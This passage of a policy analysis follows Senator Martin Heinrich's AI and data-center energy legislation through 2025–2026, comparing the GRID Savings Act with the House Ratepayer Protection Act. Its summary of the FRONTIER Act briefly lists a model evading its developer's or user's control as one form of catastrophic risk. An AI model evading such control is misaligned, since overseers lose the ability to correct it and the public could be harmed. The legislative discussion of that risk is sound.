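Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense authorization bill. Trump endorsed the effort. On November 20, Massachusetts Democrats Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren sent a letter asking their Democratic colleagues to commit to opposing the entire bill if it contained a moratorium. No one else signed the letter, which Markey's office published in *Senators Markey, Warren Urge Democratic Colleagues to Stand Firm Against Big Tech* (2025). The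 bill that congressional negotiators released in December left preemption out, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order* (2025), also from Markey's office.

Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. The order could not repeal state laws by itself, so it relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. As Arroyo (2025) explains in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify the laws that the administration considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose broadband money, and agencies were to look for other grants that they could make conditional in the same way.

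The order also told officials to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The recommendation had to exempt state laws on some subjects, including child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' purchases of AI.

No statement by Heinrich on either the defense bill attempt or the executive order has turned up. He was also not among the sponsors initially listed for two Democratic bills against the order. Markey introduced the first on December 17 with ten cosponsors, including Ben Ray Luján, New Mexico's other senator. The second, the GUARDRAILS Act of 2026, came from Brian Schatz, who had cosponsored Heinrich's first big AI bill in 2019. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*, a release from Senator Chris Murphy's office, lists five other senators as supporters.

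This is weak evidence of Heinrich's position, because senators decline to cosponsor bills they agree with for many reasons and can sign on later. His argument from May also seems to count against the order, since Congress had still not passed the bipartisan law he wanted. But he does not appear to have publicly applied that argument to the order, and Luján's signature does not establish Heinrich's view.

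Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the administration's effort had also stalled in the courts by the time House members released their own preemption bill in 2026.

### The CREATE AI Act

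Heinrich's longest-running AI project was still the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended it, and the planning task force finished its work in 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee approved his 2023 CREATE AI Act, but the bill expired. He also put $30 million for NAIRR into a Senate spending bill for fiscal 2025.

He later reintroduced the act with Rounds, Todd Young and Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey. His office's release, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, is undated. It refers to the reintroduction of another bill in July 2025 as "last July", so the senators may not have reintroduced the act until early 2026. Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a companion bill in the House.

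NAIRR would give researchers and students computing power, curated datasets, training and a shared programming interface for working with AI models. It would serve universities, nonprofits and federally funded agencies. One of its four goals is to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems developed and deployed in the United States, partly through a project with NIST, so it could help outsiders check companies' products. But Heinrich's office mentions no requirement that companies submit their models, and trade groups such as the Information Technology Industry Council supported the bill.

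Heinrich gave familiar reasons: preparing workers, keeping the country competitive and spreading the benefits of AI, including to New Mexico. He also said the country had to "rein in its potential harms" and put "the right safeguards in place". The CREATE AI Act would provide some of the research for that but not the safeguards themselves, and Heinrich didn't say what they should be.

### The American Science Acceleration Project

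On March 14, 2025, Heinrich and Rounds announced the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP), which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, according to RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). They asked the public for proposals on May 5 and promised legislation before the end of that Congress. In *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, published by his office, Heinrich said he wanted the country to "cure cancers, power our grid with fusion energy, and widely deploy superconductors" and that it had to "remove outdated barriers" to do so.

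The plan has five parts: data, computing, AI, collaboration between fields, and faster regulatory processes. The senators compared it to building the interstate highways. They wanted to bring new therapies to patients within months and connect fusion power to the grid before 2030. They had not yet decided how to measure their tenfold target, and they asked the public for clear metrics of success, among other things.

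The senators justified the target by pointing to AI methods that had sped up drug design and the screening of new materials by 10 to 50 times. But design is only part of developing a drug. If design takes two years and testing and approval take eight, designing the drug fifty times faster saves less than two years out of ten. This is presumably why the senators included the regulatory process. They wanted AI-enabled testing to shorten approvals while "raising the bar for safety", but they did not explain how it could do both.

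Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study, called the plan hopeful but "narrowly technocratic" in *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, an editorial in *Science* (Nelson, 2025). She worried that AI trained on past research would steer scientists toward small advances, and that poorer institutions would be unable to prepare their data for it. She also defended strict drug approval, because public trust in the results helps new medicines succeed. These criticisms are fair, although she wrongly described scientists as copilots for AI, when the senators wanted AI to act as a copilot for scientists.

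Nelson also contrasted the project with what she called the Trump administration's systematic defunding of American research. Neither the request for proposals nor the project's page, *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, mentions cuts to federal research budgets. We can infer little from this about Heinrich's view of the cuts, since he was unlikely to attack a Republican president in a joint project with a Republican. But the omission leaves a large gap in the plan, because better software won't make up for laboratories losing their staff.

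ASAP calls for AI companies to cooperate but imposes no duties on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it, as did groups concerned with AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. On their shared project page, Heinrich and Rounds promise "responsible development and use" of artificial general intelligence and expect it to "eventually unlock unparalleled opportunities". The page doesn't mention doomsday scenarios, which the 2024 roadmap had at least listed among the possible risks of AI.

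### Pandemics and banks

Heinrich and Rounds also reintroduced the MedShield Act in March 2025. The bill would direct the Department of Health and Human Services to use AI to detect dangerous pathogens, model their spread, develop vaccines and treatments, and manufacture them quickly. It would authorize funding through fiscal 2029. In his office's *Heinrich Reintroduces Legislation to Leverage AI For Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, Heinrich said AI could "supercharge major scientific and medical advances" and that the act would better prepare the country for "new biological threats".

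MedShield assigns duties to the health department, and its summary lists none for AI companies. MedShield could help the country respond to the kind of AI-designed pathogen that Schumer asked about in 2023, but it would not require anyone to check whether a commercial model could help create one.

In July, Heinrich reintroduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act with Rounds, Tillis and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. Under the bill, seven financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, would set up "innovation labs" where the firms they oversee could try out AI projects. A firm would apply to its main regulator and have to show that its project served the public interest, improved efficiency or competitiveness, and did not endanger the financial system.

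Heinrich argued that the country needed "regulatory guardrails that are informed by real-life use cases", according to his office's *Heinrich, Rounds, Tillis, Kim Reintroduce Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*. In this bill, the guardrails were the conditions for joining a supervised trial. The bill would place more requirements on private companies than his other three projects did, but only on financial firms that chose to apply. A company that sold an AI model to a bank would have no new duties unless it was itself a regulated firm running the test.

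## 2026: data center costs and rules for the most capable models

The bills Heinrich sponsored in 2025 required little of AI companies. In 2026 he proposed a firm obligation concerning their electricity. By then he was the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and the cost of powering data centers had become an election issue for both parties.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

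A data center pays for the electricity it uses, but serving it may require new power plants, transmission lines and transformers. *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (2026), by Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, explains that utilities can pass those costs on to all their customers. In a hypothetical example, a utility spends $100 million on a line and a substation for one data center and recovers the money over 20 years, or $5 million a year before interest and profit. The data center uses a fifth of the utility's electricity, and 400,000 other customers use the rest. If everyone shares the cost in proportion to use, the data center pays $1 million a year and the others pay $4 million, or $10 each. If the utility charges the data center for the whole upgrade, the others pay nothing. If everyone shares the cost but the data center closes after five years, the others then pay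 $12.50 a year each for equipment they may not need.

A big new customer can also lower other people's bills if it pays more toward the existing grid than it adds in costs, which largely depends on the rates regulators set. The worry in 2026 was how much demand would grow. Heinrich's Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee fact sheet, *GRID Savings Act*, cites an estimate that data centers could use up to 15.3% of the country's electricity by 2030, compared with 4.5% now. Utilities expected demand to grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, up from the 24 gigawatts they had forecast only a few years earlier.

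### The GRID Savings Act

In November 2025, Heinrich and Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chairs the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, signed a letter to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission. They supported FERC taking up Energy Secretary Chris Wright's proposal on connecting very large electricity users to the grid, according to the committee's *Heinrich, Lee Back DOE Proposal Requiring FERC Action on Large-Load Grid Connections* (2025).

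His own remarks early in 2026 were sharper. He said many developers and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers, were "really botching this out of the gate", E&E News reported in *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*. At a hearing in March he said that new large users, "especially data centers, must bear the costs associated with them coming online", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Ranking Member Heinrich Offers Solutions to Energy Affordability Crisis*.

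The White House also wanted the companies to pay, but relied on promises. In March several of the biggest hyperscalers signed its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which committed them to cover their own generation and transmission costs. The number of signatories grew from seven to 200, including utilities and Republican governors, but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. In June FERC unanimously declined to take over large connections from the states. It ordered the regional grid operators to justify or rework their rules.

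Heinrich introduced the GRID Savings Act, S. 5199, on August 3, 2026. It would give FERC the authority it had declined to assert, and require it to use that authority. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* describes what FERC's rule would have to contain for any user that needs 150 megawatts or more at a single connection point:

- The user pays directly for certain connection costs, and pays up front for upgrades to the wider network.
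- It provides financial security, so that other customers don't inherit the bill if its project fails.
- The estimated and final costs become public, along with the alternatives considered.
- Connecting the user must not make the grid less reliable.
- The user may choose to fund larger regional lines and receive a right to transmission service in return.

Heinrich argued that new power plants have had to follow similar rules for two decades. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026), he said the companies had promised to protect other customers and that his bill "gives teeth to that commitment". *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (Siegel, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast, "Pledges are great, but show me the reality."

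One reason to want a law is that a company can walk away from a pledge. The fact sheet gives a better reason, that the pledge leaves open how the companies will pay. Even if a company intends to keep its word, someone has to decide which upgrades it caused and what they cost. If the company and the utility settle that privately, other customers can't easily check the result. In January, *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a report by outside experts published by Vanderbilt University, had similarly called for large users to pay for the local infrastructure they make necessary, under publicly available rates.

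Heinrich's summary says his cost rules would be "consistent with" those for power plants. Under FERC's standard terms, a power plant owner who pays up front for network upgrades can often get the money back over time as credits against transmission charges, though some regional markets leave more of the cost with the owner. How much other customers saved would therefore depend on how FERC treated refunds.

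Latitude Media notes that the bill effectively exempts the main Texas grid, which has more large projects waiting to connect than any other. Eighteen states already have special data center rates in effect or approved. Half of those rates start at 50 megawatts or less, and none starts above 100. A 120-megawatt data center would therefore fall under many state rules but not Heinrich's bill. Latitude Media also expects FERC's orders to the grid operators to produce results much faster than a national rule would.

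Heinrich was asking for federal authority over something states had long handled. That is compatible with his opposition to the 2025 moratorium, since this time Congress would require a federal rule.

### The blocked House bill

The House took up its own bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it with Castor on June 18, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a Senate version in July. A House committee approved the House bill 52 to 0, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, as Duyshart reports in *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* for the National Association of Counties, which endorsed the bill.

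The next day Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the roll call but fails if any senator objects. Heinrich objected, saying "It's not enough to tell states to consider making data centers pay," according to International Business Times' *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost Of AI* (2026). He wanted "real legislation with real teeth" instead of "voluntary pledges or suggestions to states". He then offered the GRID Savings Act as an alternative, but Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected.

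Husted answered that the House bill had overwhelming support from both parties and that the Senate had missed a chance to act before the midterms. "I will be back to push this issue forward," he said, as News Talk 550 KFYI reported in *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026). In July, he had argued in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jon Husted, that America had to build energy infrastructure to lead in AI, but without passing the cost on to families and small businesses. Heinrich says much the same, so they disagreed mainly about who should make the rule and whether it should be binding.

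| | GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | Ratepayer Protection Act (Evans) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | FERC | Each state's utility regulator |
| What the regulator must do | Issue a binding rule | Consider adopting a standard |
| Who would pay | Any user of 150 megawatts or more | Data centers of 100 megawatts or more |
| For what | Grid connections and certain transmission upgrades | The full added cost of generation, transmission and distribution |

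Heinrich was right that the House bill would not make any company pay. It amends a 1978 law that requires state regulators to consider certain federal standards but lets them reject those standards. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also updates that law's provision on earlier and pending proceedings, so states could probably rely in part on work they had already done.

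But the standard itself covers more than Heinrich's bill does. It applies to smaller data centers and includes power plants, often the most expensive part of serving them. Suppose the utility in the earlier example also needs a $300 million power plant, and shares that cost in the same way. The plant adds $30 a year to each of the other customers' bills, on top of the $10 for the line and substation. Heinrich's bill could save them the $10 but would leave the $30 to state regulators. The House bill would save them all $40 in a state that adopted the standard, and nothing in a state that declined. (These numbers are invented too.)

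Heinrich's bill probably covers less because federal law mostly leaves power plants and local distribution to the states. Its narrower scope also means the two bills don't conflict much, since Congress could tell FERC to charge data centers for transmission and ask the states to deal with the rest.

The best argument for blocking the House bill is that a weak law would let Congress tell voters it had dealt with the problem, making a stronger law harder to pass. That is plausible, though nearly every House Democrat who voted evidently thought the bill was worth having. It might have pushed more states to adopt the kind of rates that 18 already had, and Heinrich could still have pursued his own bill if it passed. His objection is also a little awkward because, in the 2024 roadmap, he and three colleagues only asked committees to "consider" most of the safeguards they discussed.

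Other lawmakers also wanted something firmer than a pledge. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, complained in June that companies were still trying to "finagle their way" out of paying and said Congress needed to pass a law, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Other Democrats wanted to go much further than Heinrich, including Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who endorsed a national moratorium on data centers. Heinrich's bill would allow construction to continue and set terms for connecting data centers to the grid.

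His objection blocked only the faster procedure. Republican leaders could still have scheduled an ordinary vote, but the Senate had little time left before the elections. On September 28, as the Senate began its last week in session before the midterms, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before November.

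Heinrich co-wrote a separate energy bill that moved faster, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653), which would create a single federal process for approving large power lines, according to Heatmap News' *Martin Heinrich on What's Next for Permitting Reform* (2026). The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it (Duyshart and Nober, 2026, *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*). The bill could help supply data centers with power, but that doesn't settle who pays to connect them. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican leading talks on permitting, said in June that data centers had not become part of the talks.

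### The FRONTIER Act and a select committee

The electricity bills would apply to a data center whatever its computers were doing. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had worked on the CREATE AI Act, proposed rules for the models themselves. The text of his bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July 22. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and deals with "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of three ways:

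- by giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and uses the results to decide whether to release the models or use them internally. An outside auditor with no financial ties to the company would check its compliance every year.

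The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would face a stricter review. An organization licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Companies would choose their own risk thresholds, subject to the department's minimum requirements.

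Obernolte's bill applies based on the computing power behind a model and the size of its developer, while Heinrich's 2023 idea for testing depended on a product's use. We can't tell whether Heinrich would vote for the bill from his earlier support for testing or from his statements on the GRID Savings Act, which are about electricity costs.

Ben Ray Luján, New Mexico's other senator, proposed a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the Senate's regular committees. Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In 2023 Heinrich wanted to let the existing committees take the lead and then fill the gaps they left. A select committee that only investigated would fit that approach fairly well, but one that wrote the main AI bill would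 not. Luján's proposal does not show which Heinrich would prefer now.

### After the midterms

Democrats did very well in the November elections, according to the headline of Heatmap News' *How the Blue Tsunami Strengthened the Permitting Bill* (2026). The party's plans for fast action on AI suggest it expects to control the Senate in January. If it does, Heinrich will probably chair the energy committee, since he is its senior Democrat.

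Siegel reported in August that Heinrich was promising an aggressive agenda on electricity demand from data centers if he became chair of the energy committee, with the GRID Savings Act as a top priority. He would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January. As chair, he could schedule hearings and committee votes on it. Rules for AI models like those in the FRONTIER Act would more naturally go to the Commerce Committee, so he would have much less control over them.

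The bill would also need Republican support. Most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, whose administration chose a voluntary pledge, could veto it. Heinrich has some common ground with Wright, who has argued that FERC already has authority over large connections to the interstate grid, and with Lee, who signed the 2025 letter asking the commission to take up the issue.
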